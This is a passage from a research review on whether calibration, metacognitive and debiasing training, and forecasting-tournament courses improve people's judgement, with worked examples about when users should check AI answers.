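The analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions and gave 20 ranges, all about the populations of large cities, about a week before the course and again after it, usually within a few days. Their ranges were much too narrow before the course, and their calibration on the range questions improved greatly (by 1.05 standard deviations of the individual changes). On the true-or-false questions, they were underconfident before the course and became more so. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, so their average confidence must have fallen by more than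 four percentage points.

Average overconfidence across both kinds of question fell from 21 points to 1. The final average was this low because two opposite errors cancelled out. The published averages imply that after the course the analysts were still overconfident by roughly 14 points or more on the ranges, and underconfident by at least 12 on the true-or-false questions.

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident in general, rather than better at judging their own accuracy. The analysts lowered their confidence both where it was too high and where it was too low. Better judges would have raised it in the second case. If the course had taught a general skill, people who improved on one kind of question should also have tended to improve on the other, but the correlation between the two gains was −0.06. The course content also fits this interpretation, because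 it covered overconfidence much more than underconfidence, and a premortem involves looking only for reasons to doubt an answer.

The shift in confidence is clear, but the study is less informative about whether the analysts' insight improved. With 70 people, a correlation of −0.06 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.2, and short tests tend to make correlations look weaker than they are. The study also had no control group. Kelly and Mandel compared average confidence with average accuracy, but did not report whether the analysts were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, so they could have missed an improvement in that ability.

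*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* reports more favourable results. In the study, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of general training modestly reduced their overconfidence and improved their Brier scores, which suggests that the benefit can carry over to a subject the training did not cover. But a simple shift towards caution will also improve the scores of people who start out overconfident, so the result is compatible with Kelly and Mandel's explanation.

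### The dispute over metacognitive training

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, tried to train people to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, an ability Kelly and Mandel did not measure. They measured this as metacognitive efficiency, the ratio of meta-d-prime to d-prime.

In an online experiment, people chose the brighter of two images and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Each person made 2,160 choices over eight training sessions. The program adjusted the brightness so that everyone got about 75% right, because otherwise a change in skill at the task could have looked like a change in how well people judged their own accuracy. After every 27 choices, the 29 people in the trained group earned points for how closely their confidence matched their accuracy. The 32 people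 in the control group earned points for the level of difficulty they reached.

Calibration improved in the trained group and declined in the control group. The improvement extended to a type of image the training had not used and to a memory test in which people picked out an image they had seen before. Metacognitive efficiency also rose, but the data were inconclusive on whether that gain carried over to the memory test. Unlike the intelligence analysts, the trained group became more confident on average.

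In *Metacognitive Improvement*, Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022) noticed that much of the change came suddenly, at the start of the training. They identified two confounds, meaning differences other than the training that could explain the result. One was that people could earn points in the training sessions but not in the earlier baseline session, and rewards alone can raise confidence.

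The other confound was the confidence scale. The scoring rule treated a rating of 1 as a 0% chance of being right, although a guess between two images is right half the time. Someone guessing would score an average of 0.50 per choice with a rating of 1, and 0.72 with a rating of 2 or 3. People could therefore raise their scores just by avoiding the lowest rating.

Carpenter and colleagues had considered whether a general rise in confidence could explain their results. In their simulations, such a rise improved the calibration score but lowered metacognitive efficiency, whereas efficiency increased in the real data. Rouy and colleagues argue that efficiency could have increased without any better insight, because people who mostly use the top two ratings may find it easier to apply them consistently than people who use all four.

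Rouy and colleagues reanalysed the original data and found no clear evidence that efficiency had improved more in the trained group than in the control group between the first and last training sessions. They then repeated the training with points in every session and a confidence scale on which 1 meant a 50% chance. Efficiency did not rise more among their 18 participants than it had in Carpenter and colleagues' control group. The data were about six times as likely if the training had no effect as if it had one, which they describe as moderate evidence for no effect.

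This replication had no new control group, and only 18 of the 69 people who completed the first session remained after dropouts, technical problems and exclusions. Efficiency may also have been high from the start, leaving little room for improvement. The main test measured efficiency, so better calibration could still carry over from one task to another. Rouy and colleagues accept that a general adjustment of confidence can be useful.

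A much larger study, *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022), also casts doubt on whether feedback improves insight. It compared people who received feedback after each choice with people who received none, using 518 participants and up to seven days of practice. Feedback reduced biases, including biases in confidence, but did not improve sensitivity. Participants learned whether their choices were correct, so the study did not directly test Carpenter and colleagues' method, which scored people on calibration.

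*Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*, by Zhai, Yang and colleagues, pooled 46 articles and found an average improvement of 0.59 standard deviations. However, 35 of the studies used scores from questionnaires or interviews, and only five measured metacognitive efficiency. Only five measured metacognitive sensitivity, with an average gain of 0.33 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.71). Zhai and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

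There is therefore much better evidence that feedback can change how much confidence people report than that it helps them sense which of their answers are wrong. An employer should not buy a calibration course expecting it to help staff sense when they are wrong.

### Better decisions about when to use help

Knowing one's average accuracy can still improve decisions. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, studied when people choose reminders over their own memory. Participants dragged numbered circles off a screen in order and had to remember special instructions for some of them. In each round, they could rely on memory and earn 10 points per remembered instruction, or set reminders and earn fewer points for each. Someone who remembers 60% of the instructions unaided and all of them with reminders should use reminders only when they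 earn more than 6 points per instruction that way.

In the first experiment, 164 people practised the task five times without reminders. Half of them predicted their score before each round and afterwards saw the prediction, their actual score and whether they had been over- or underconfident. This trained group's predictions of their performance in the main task were off by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with 26 for the group that only practised. Both groups used reminders too readily, but the trained group's bias was about half as large (0.81 points against 1.60).

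The second experiment divided 416 people into four groups to find out which part of the training mattered.

| Training | Error in predicted score (percentage points) | Distance from best reminder strategy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Practice only** | 25.4 | 2.42 |
| **Practice and prediction** | 28.2 | 2.29 |
| **Practice, prediction and actual score** | 17.5 | 1.86 |
| **All of these, plus a statement of over- or underconfidence** | 19.4 | 1.99 |

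People improved on both measures when they made predictions and also saw the actual score, but not when they only made predictions. Telling them that they had been over- or underconfident did not help further.

These figures count the size of each person's error and ignore its direction. Ngai and Gilbert had not registered this analysis in advance. Their registered measures, in which overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out, showed no improvement in the second experiment. A plausible explanation is that feedback that makes some people more confident and others less confident can leave the average unchanged. Still, the full training had only a small effect on reminder use (0.26 standard deviations), which was statistically significant in a one-sided test but would have narrowly missed significance in the usual two-sided test.

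Confidence moved in both directions in Ngai and Gilbert's study, whereas the analysts became less confident even where they were already underconfident. One possible reason is that Ngai and Gilbert's participants saw their own results on the same task in which they later had to make decisions, while the analysts' course had stressed overconfidence in general. Ngai and Gilbert's task also made metacognition easier, because participants only had to know how much they would remember overall, not which instructions they would forget.

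### What calibration can and cannot do for an AI user

People who lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer can still learn how often such answers are wrong, which helps them decide when to check. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. Checking an answer takes 5 minutes and always reveals an error, while each missed error wastes 30 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is above one in six. A user who thinks the AI is wrong one time in twenty will check nothing and lose 600 minutes to errors. A user trained to know the true rate of one in five will check everything and spend 500 minutes, 100 fewer.

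The user in the earlier Brier score example can do better, because 12 of the 20 answers that this user found suspicious were wrong, compared with 8 of the 80 safer ones. Checking only the suspicious answers takes 100 minutes and saves 360, a net gain of 260 minutes. Calibration helps here too, because a user who knows that only one in ten of the safer answers is wrong can see that checking them would take more time than it saved.

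Practice at stating confidence won't teach the first user to sort answers in this way. The user needs knowledge of the subject or of the AI's typical faults, as the art history lecture provided for paintings and sculptures. Feedback on an AI's own answers might provide some of that knowledge, but a calibration course built on general quiz questions does not.

The error rate a user has learned must also match the AI and the task. If a better model gets only 2 of 100 answers wrong, a user who still expects 20 errors will spend 500 minutes checking to save 60 minutes.

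## Training people to avoid reasoning biases

Debiasing training tries to change how people reach an answer, whereas calibration training changes how sure they say they are of it. A reasoning bias is a tendency to make predictable mistakes. If such biases lead people to accept wrong AI answers, teaching people about these biases might improve discrimination, which calibration training mostly left unchanged.

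One example is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of self-diagnosis with AI, suggests that someone who already suspects a particular illness may become surer of it when a chatbot agrees, even if other explanations remain plausible, and may dismiss the chatbot when it disagrees. Another example is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number or suggestion one sees, which might be an AI's answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists training or design that counteracts such mental shortcuts as a possible remedy for automation bias.

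### What the training teaches

A typical lesson defines a bias and gives examples. But Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) note in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, a review discussed below, that abstract knowledge of biases has not been enough to reduce them. Most courses therefore also teach habits that work against the bias.

The best-known technique is to "consider the opposite", which means asking why one's first judgement could be wrong. Suppose a chatbot says that a shop's sales fell because it raised its prices. Someone with this habit would ask what else could explain the fall, and might check whether sales also fell for products whose prices stayed the same. The premortem in the intelligence analysts' calibration course is a version of this technique.

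Some courses also teach people to test a belief by looking for cases that would disprove it. To test the rule that a chatbot's citations are always real, a person would look for a fake citation instead of collecting real ones. In a related exercise, a baker replaces the sugar in a cake with honey, changes two other ingredients, and the cake turns out well. To find out whether the honey was responsible, the baker should go back to sugar and keep the other two changes.

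Lessons on base rates teach people to consider how common something is before judging a particular case. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and an AI flags 9 of them along with 99 of the 990 healthy patients. The AI classifies 90% of the patients correctly, but only 9 of the 108 it flags have the disease. A doctor who ignores how rare the disease is will trust those flags far too much. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) identifies this mistake, called base-rate neglect, as especially relevant to medical decisions made with AI.

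Courses come in several formats. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* describes a three-hour class for groups of 6 to 17 students, who learned about several biases and practised recognising the same bias in different situations. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes a much shorter online exercise in which people answer three questions that tend to provoke biased answers, see the right answers with explanations, and write a summary of what they learned. Videos and computer games are the most thoroughly tested formats.

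### A game and a video

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared a game of about an hour with a half-hour video. The research arm of the US intelligence agencies funded the work and chose six biases that affect intelligence analysis. The first experiment covered three, including confirmation bias, and the second the other three, including anchoring.

The video defined each bias, showed actors committing it and suggested ways to avoid it. In the first experiment's game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, players searched for a missing neighbour and faced decisions likely to elicit the biases. After each of the three levels, experts explained the biases. Players also saw how biased their decisions had been and did practice problems with immediate feedback.

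The researchers randomly assigned people to the game or the video and tested them before training, immediately afterward, and again online 8 weeks later in the first experiment or 12 weeks later in the second. Of the 481 people who completed the laboratory sessions, 388 completed the last test. The table gives the reduction in bias since the first test, in standard deviations.

| | Game: straight after | Game: follow-up | Video: straight after | Video: follow-up |
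|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment, all three biases** | 1.68 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| **Confirmation bias** | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| **Second experiment, all three biases** | 1.74 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 1.07 |
| **Anchoring** | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| **Representativeness** | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

Representativeness is the habit of judging how likely something is by how typical it looks, which often leads people to ignore base rates. The game had large effects for an hour or less of training. It reduced biased answers by 46% in the first experiment and 32% in the second, and the reductions at the follow-ups were 35% and 24%.

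The main weakness is that neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests more than once. Korteling and colleagues describe another experiment in which people who watched a video unrelated to biases were also less biased eight weeks later, although they improved less than people who had played debiasing games. The comparison between game and video is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. Some of the researchers had helped make the games, but independent analysts checked the results.

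Anchoring may be the bias most like accepting an AI's first suggestion, but Korteling and colleagues consider the anchoring result meaningless because answers to the questions meant to measure it correlated too weakly with one another.

In the first experiment, the game reduced people's biases more than the video did, but people who had watched the video did better on a test of recognising biases and telling them apart. Straight after the training, they scored 69 out of 100, compared with 59 for those who had played the game. A quiz on the names of biases is therefore a poor way to judge a course.

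Morewedge and colleagues also checked whether players had learned only the exact problems in the game. The test covered six forms of confirmation bias, and the game taught three of them. Immediately after the game, players had improved about equally on the taught forms (0.78) and the untaught ones (0.79). Eight weeks later, the gains were 0.24 on the taught forms and 0.65 on the untaught ones. Players had evidently learned something more general than the answers to particular puzzles, but the untaught forms were still on the same kind of test.

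### A hidden test on business students

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested the first game under more natural conditions. Graduate business students at HEC Paris could sign up for training advertised as improving their managerial decisions. They also had to solve a business case in one of their ordinary courses, with no sign that it was connected to the training. Some students happened to play the game before the case, while others were due to play it afterwards and served as the untrained comparison group.

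In the case, the student leads a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. The story and the potential winnings favour racing. But two graphs, one of engine failures and one of races without failures, together show that the engine is almost certain to fail at that day's low temperature, so withdrawing is the right choice. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

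Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students. The difference is 13 percentage points, or a 19% reduction in wrong decisions. The published paper gives the reduction as 29%, which does not match its own rates. Korteling and colleagues use the correct 19%, but they misread it as transfer in only 19% of the students and dismiss the result. The figure compares the two groups' error rates and doesn't count the individuals who benefited.

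The students were not assigned at random, and those who trained early may have been better decision makers to begin with. The early group scored slightly higher on a three-question reflection test (2.44 against 2.18). The effect remained after adjusting for that score, grades and other characteristics. It also appeared among the 50 students who played the game within a day of the case. In that group, 50% of those already trained chose to race, compared with 86% of the others. Students who chose sessions so close together probably differed little, so self-selection is a less likely explanation. But Sellier and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance.

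A harder problem is that withdrawing was both the cautious choice and the correct one, so training that simply made students warier of risk would also have led more of them to withdraw. Sellier and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for students' confidence in their decisions, and the effect remained, though it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). But confidence is a poor measure of caution, since a cautious student can be very sure that withdrawing is right.

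The students' written reasons don't show whether training improved their judgement or only made them more cautious. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07) but not clearly more against it (1.23, compared with 1.08), and they paid no more attention to temperature, the crucial clue. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have needed a second case in which the graphs favoured racing, just as a test of whether people can detect AI errors needs some correct answers.

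The study is also weak evidence that the effect lasts. Among the 57 students who had played the game 43 to 52 days before the case, 63.2% chose to race. Sellier and colleagues found no reliable difference between them and the students trained more recently, 56.8% of whom raced. But the students trained earlier also didn't differ reliably from the untrained students. The gap between those two groups was 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated here from the published rates, of about −6 to 24. The benefit may have lasted seven weeks or mostly disappeared, and there were too few students to tell which.

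### The pooled evidence

Results from a wider range of courses are less impressive. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants in educational settings. In the 41 trials that compared how often trained and untrained people committed biases, training reduced bias by an average of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

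Even that may be too high, because every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias and there was some risk of publication bias. Swaryandini and colleagues also question how deep the learning goes and whether it carries over outside the classroom. They conclude that training can reduce biases on the tasks it targets but has not yet been shown to improve real-world decisions.

The much larger effects in Morewedge and colleagues' experiments don't contradict this average, because they compare people with their own earlier scores. The pooled figure compares trained people with an untrained group, which excludes improvement from repeated testing. The games may also have been better than most courses. In *Change my mind* (2025), a University of Queensland news report on the review, one of the review's researchers says that practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain biases.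 Another says that overconfidence is relatively easy to shift, which fits the results of calibration training. The review found representativeness hard to overcome, but it was the bias that changed most in Morewedge and colleagues' second experiment. Teaching people to use base rates may therefore have a smaller effect than that experiment suggests.

Korteling and colleagues looked for lasting effects and found only 12 studies that had tested people at least 14 days after training. Eleven of these involved games or videos, mostly aimed at the same few biases. In most of them the games still had an effect at the later test, but no study tested people more than 12 weeks after training. The three-hour class was also among the 12, and four weeks later its only reliable benefit was a better combined score on four statistical biases, including base-rate neglect.

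Only one study, the one in Paris, met the review's standard for transfer, which required an unannounced test of real behaviour in a different and realistic setting. That standard is strict, and the review searched for the words "debiasing" or "bias mitigation", so it could have missed research on teaching statistics or general decision making, such as forecasting tournaments in which some participants took a short course in probability that included base rates. The review shows that researchers had done little to test transfer, but it doesn't show that transfer fails.

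Korteling and colleagues nevertheless doubt that a short course changes how people think. They argue that biases come from the basic workings of the brain, which cannot simply set aside information it has absorbed. Players of the game may have learned a "trick" of looking for disconfirming evidence whenever they notice a hypothesis to test. That would not change their broader habit of noticing, believing and remembering whatever fits their existing views.

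### National risk analysts

There is less evidence from professionals. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested a 40-minute lesson with experts who estimate the chances of disasters such as floods, pandemics and wars for a European government. The lesson consisted of a short lecture and a group exercise based on the racing case from Paris. The researchers got usable results from 56 analysts, about half of those in the country, and 116 master's students in related subjects.

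The analysts and the students both showed less confirmation bias after the lesson, and they improved by about the same amount. The analysts had started with less bias, even on questions unrelated to national risks. But even after the lesson, analysts still gave the biased answer on at least 35% of the questions, and students on at least 45%.

The experiment suggests that experienced professionals can benefit from such a lesson, but it doesn't establish how much. Everyone received the training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice on the first test. Heerma van Voss and colleagues gave half of each group the two sets of questions in reverse order, which rules out an easier second test as the explanation, but not practice. The second test also came straight after the lesson, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

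### From reasoning biases to AI errors

None of these experiments asked people to judge AI answers. Many AI errors are simple factual mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues list experiments in which the AI gave people incorrect details about cars or wrong answers to medical questions. Someone who asks a chatbot for the maximum dose of a medicine may have no earlier belief to protect and no faulty reasoning to correct. If the chatbot gives the wrong number, even an unbiased reader who doesn't know the right one may believe it.

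Considering the opposite could help indirectly, by leading people to check an answer. A reader who asks how a chatbot's suggested dose could be wrong might think that it confused adult and child doses, and then look at the label. If the reader only becomes doubtful and doesn't check, they know no more about the dose than before.

Experiments with AI advice give mixed support for the idea. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research in which people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when the system gave reasons its answer might be wrong than when it gave reasons its answer was right. A trained user would have to think of those reasons without help. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people read a language model's arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but not overall.

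In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) questions whether accepting AI advice is a bias. He re-examines experiments in which people predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, but it was right only about 60% of the time. Collins argues that it was sensible to trust the stated figure. The researchers tried to reduce "anchoring" in several ways, such as allowing more time when the AI was unsure. Judging from the published charts, Collins concludes that people who followed less of the wrong advice also followed less of the right advice, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

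More doubt would be especially harmful for people who already reject too much good advice. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that people overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those cases. A course can also overcorrect people's biases. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* reports a warning that techniques meant to correct intelligence analysts' biases could produce the opposite biases, such as underconfidence instead of overconfidence.

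Even a useful habit may not come to mind when someone needs it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in *Rewiring decision-making* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024), thought training could at best teach people to reason when something prompts them to, and that "the world doesn't provide cues". The Paris students had no reminder, so their result is some evidence against this view. AI users also have a possible cue that most decision makers lack, because each answer arrives at a recognisable moment and could become the signal to stop and check.

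Training seems most likely to help when an AI's wrong answer is one that also tempts people, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. The short online exercise described in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* has improved people's scores on a similar set of puzzles. Someone who has worked out that the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs five cents has good reason to reject a chatbot's answer of ten and accept an answer of five, so they would be better at telling wrong answers from right ones. However, the exercise ends by telling people to think carefully during the next task, so the improvement may depend on a recent reminder.

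*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also provides some indirect evidence from the military. It finds that people at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, are less prone to automation bias than the general public, and suggests that military education may have helped. But the academy selects its students, who may have differed from the public before they arrived, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of any particular course.

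A direct trial could use the same kind of hidden test as the one in Paris. Some weeks after a debiasing course, trained and untrained people would receive AI answers as part of their ordinary work, with no mention of the course. Researchers would score how well people caught false facts and tempting reasoning mistakes separately, to see whether the course helped with both.

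## What forecasting tournaments show about training and practice

Most of the debiasing experiments tested people within hours or weeks of a lesson, on problems the researchers had written. Forecasting tournaments provide a longer test on real events. Participants estimate the chances of future events, and the organisers score the estimates once the outcomes are known. The largest such experiment was run by the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers and researchers that competed in tournaments between 2011 and 2015. It randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probability and others to no course.

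### How the tournaments worked

The sponsor was the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence research agency that also funded the debiasing games. Five university-based groups competed at first, including the Good Judgment Project. Its forecasts were so much more accurate that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups after two years.

Each of the four seasons lasted about nine months and had 100 to 150 questions on politics and economics, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Volunteers chose which questions to answer, gave a probability for each outcome, and could revise their forecasts until the question closed. A forecast counted every day until the forecaster changed it.

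The project used the original form of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2 and is twice as large as the version introduced earlier. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of a 90% forecast, which scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.50. Forecasters could see their scores and rankings. They received gift certificates worth up to $250 for taking part, but no money for accuracy.

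### What the course taught

The online course was given at the start of the season and took less than an hour. It taught people to begin with a comparison class, meaning a set of similar past cases, and to use historical trends with care. They also learned to average estimates from several sources, use mathematical models where these existed, and watch for common biases such as overconfidence. Trainees took a short test, said how confident they were in their answers, and found out which were right. In the first season, a separate group took a scenario course instead, which taught them to imagine different futures and question their assumptions. Later versions added advice on politics, such as working out who holds power and what they want.

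One question from the first season shows how to use a comparison class. On 1 September 2011, forecasters had to estimate the chance of a deadly confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by 31 December. According to Mellers and colleagues, the base rate for a four-month period was about 20%, so 20% was a sensible first forecast.

The forecast should then fall as time passes without a clash. A 20% chance of a clash over four months means an 80% chance of none. If a clash is equally likely at any time, the chance of none in two months is the square root of 0.8, or about 89%, so the forecast on 1 November, with two months left, should be about 11%. By 1 December it should be about 5%. News of rising tension would be a reason to raise the forecast.

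The project's best forecasters started near 20% and gradually lowered their estimates. Then, on 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. The method was still good, because if one such event in five happens, a person who always says 20% will average 0.32, much better than the 0.50 for always saying 50%.

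### Gains over four seasons

Trained forecasters had better average scores than untrained ones in every season, and the difference was statistically significant each time. The scores below are rounded, so the two courses in the first season have the same score but slightly different improvements.

| Season | Untrained people | Brier score | Trained people | Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
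| **2011–12, probability course** | 152 | 0.42 | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| **2011–12, scenario course** | 152 | 0.42 | 113 | 0.38 | 11% |
| **2012–13** | 194 | 0.39 | 205 | 0.34 | 12% |
| **2013–14** | 116 | 0.34 | 97 | 0.32 | 6% |
| **2014–15** | 131 | 0.38 | 102 | 0.35 | 7% |

The gain was about 0.5 standard deviations between individual forecasters in the first two seasons and 0.3 in the last two, calculated here from the published averages. Swaryandini and colleagues' review of debiasing courses found an average effect of 0.26. The tournament and course results are not strictly comparable. Luck affects an average over dozens of forecasts less than it affects a short test score, so the same improvement looks larger in the tournaments.

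It is unclear why the gain was smaller in the later seasons. The course, the questions and many of the participants had changed, and with groups of this size some of the decline could be due to chance.

The trained group was still ahead at the end of each season, many months after the course. The questions were new and ranged from bond yields to Ebola, so people must have learned something more general than the answers to the exercises.

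### Better discrimination or more caution

A better Brier score can come from calibration alone, so Mellers and colleagues scored calibration and resolution (discrimination) separately. In the first two seasons, training improved both, and the statistical evidence was stronger for resolution. The laboratory courses in calibration had mostly left discrimination unchanged.

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found a larger effect on confidence than on accuracy. They analysed 494,552 forecasts from the first three seasons, comparing forecasters' confidence in the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome occurred.

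| | Average confidence | Correct predictions | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alone, untrained** | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| **Alone, trained** | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| **In a team, untrained** | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| **In a team, trained** | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Overconfidence was only about 3 points across the project, and training and teamwork together brought it below 1. For people working alone, nearly two-thirds of the drop in overconfidence from training came from lower confidence and the rest from more correct predictions. Forecasters remained too sure of themselves at the top of the scale, where they were right 84% of the time when they said they were 100% certain.

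*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) used a statistical model to explain why scores improved. In the model, bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low, and information is how much a forecaster's judgement draws on evidence relevant to the outcome. Noise is variation in judgement that is unrelated to the outcome, such as when a forecaster says 60% on Monday and 80% on Friday without having learned anything relevant in between.

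For people working alone, the course reduced the Brier score by about 7%. Less noise accounted for 6.2 percentage points of this, less bias for 0.8 and more information for none. The trained forecasters apparently used relevant evidence more consistently but did not find or use more of it. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the course helped people turn vague hunches into numbers. Someone who realises that 95% means odds of 19 to 1, while 90% means only 9 to 1, will choose between them more carefully.

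Reducing noise still improves discrimination, because random variation makes likely and unlikely events harder to tell apart. The model's estimates imply that the correlation between a forecaster's reading of the evidence and the forces that decide the outcome rose from 0.30 to 0.33. The gain is small, but simple caution doesn't seem to explain it. If trained people had just moved every forecast towards 50%, the estimates should have shown less information and more bias, but both barely changed. This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, and the main analysis used only yes-or-no questions and the forecasts in place 30 days before the outcome.

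Teamwork helped more than the course did. The project randomly assigned some people to online teams, where they shared information and criticised one another's reasoning. On the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score, where lower is better, Satopää and colleagues report an average of 0.19 for trained people working alone and 0.14 for trained teams. The course had improved the score of people working alone only from 0.21 to 0.19. Teams of "superforecasters" did better still, but the project had picked them from the most accurate 2% of the previous season's forecasters, so their results don't measure the effect of training.

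### A two-minute warning for security officials

A more recent experiment improved scores almost entirely by making participants more cautious. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) covers 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement, for example, was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned current facts, and some were forecasts.

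Before starting, a random subset of the officials saw a calibration graph from earlier surveys and read that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. They spent an average of two minutes on this material. Their average Brier score, on the 0-to-1 scale, was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. This improvement of about 6% was similar to the one in the Good Judgment Project's later seasons, but 91% of the officials' improvement came from greater caution.

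The warning worked because the officials were so overconfident. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. Even the group that read the warning did worse on average than someone who answered 50% to everything, which would score 0.25. The same warning would probably do little for forecasters who were overconfident by only four points. Each official took a single survey, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

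The survey also found that people tended to believe whichever statement they were shown. For example, half of the participants estimated the chance that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%, possibly because it is easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. The same tendency may make people more likely to believe an AI's answer.

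### What practice added

Taking part in an earlier season did not significantly improve untrained forecasters' scores, even though they made an average of between 87 and 149 forecasts each per season and saw how they scored. In the second season, untrained newcomers and untrained returners both averaged 0.39. In the third, the returners did slightly worse than the newcomers (0.36 against 0.33). Moore and colleagues likewise found that people with two or three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one. These comparisons are not randomised, because returners chose to come back, but one would expect the keener and more successful forecasters to return, which would favour the experienced group.

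People who made more forecasts on the same question tended to be more accurate, at least in the first three seasons. In the first season, trained people made an average of 1.58 forecasts per question and untrained people 1.35. The project's researchers treated repeated forecasting as a form of focused practice, but it also lets people update their forecasts in response to news. Trained people were still more accurate after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for the number of forecasts and the date of the first one, so the course did more than encourage people to return to questions.

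In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) found that the best forecasters revised often and by small amounts. Forecasters who did this had the lowest calibration error and the best discrimination (0.293, compared with 0.174 for those who made large, infrequent changes). Trained forecasters revised about 15% more often than untrained ones, but that difference was not statistically significant. Their revisions were also about 12% smaller, which accounted for an estimated 29% of the effect of training on accuracy, with a wide margin of error (9% to 55%).

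Telling forecasters to make smaller revisions would probably not help. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, the scores got up to 4% worse. Good forecasters seem to have made small revisions because their first estimates were good. The course may have helped by teaching people to start from a base rate, which leaves less to correct later.

### Who took part and who was counted

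The volunteers were unusual. To join, they needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests. In the first two seasons, 64% had some postgraduate education and 83% were men. According to Moore and colleagues, most spent several hours a week on their forecasts, and some spent more than ten. Employees sent on a compulsory course may put in much less effort.

The yearly scores also leave out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer. In the first season, the project assigned an average of 177 people to each of its groups, but this rule left 152 in the untrained group and only 119 and 113 in the two trained groups. Mellers and colleagues report that trained people attempted fewer questions that season. The rule may therefore have removed more of the less committed people from the trained groups than from the untrained group, which would make the courses look better than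 they were. This can't explain the whole effect, because Mellers and colleagues' own analysis included nearly all of the first season's 1,593 survey forecasters and found a clear benefit from training.

Untrained forecasters received no substitute course, so some of the difference between the groups could reflect the encouragement of having had special instruction. But the trained group didn't report working longer. In the fourth season, trained forecasters reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and explaining their forecasts, compared with 4.1 hours for untrained forecasters, and the gap was not significant.

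Returning forecasters stayed in the same group, and the trained ones took the new version of the course each year. The project therefore shows that the benefit of a course can last a season, but not whether the benefit of a single course lasts several years. The gap between trained and untrained people was wider among returners than among newcomers, at 13% against 10% in the second season and 9% against 3% in the third. Repeating the course may have helped, but each group of newcomers had only 44 to 60 people.

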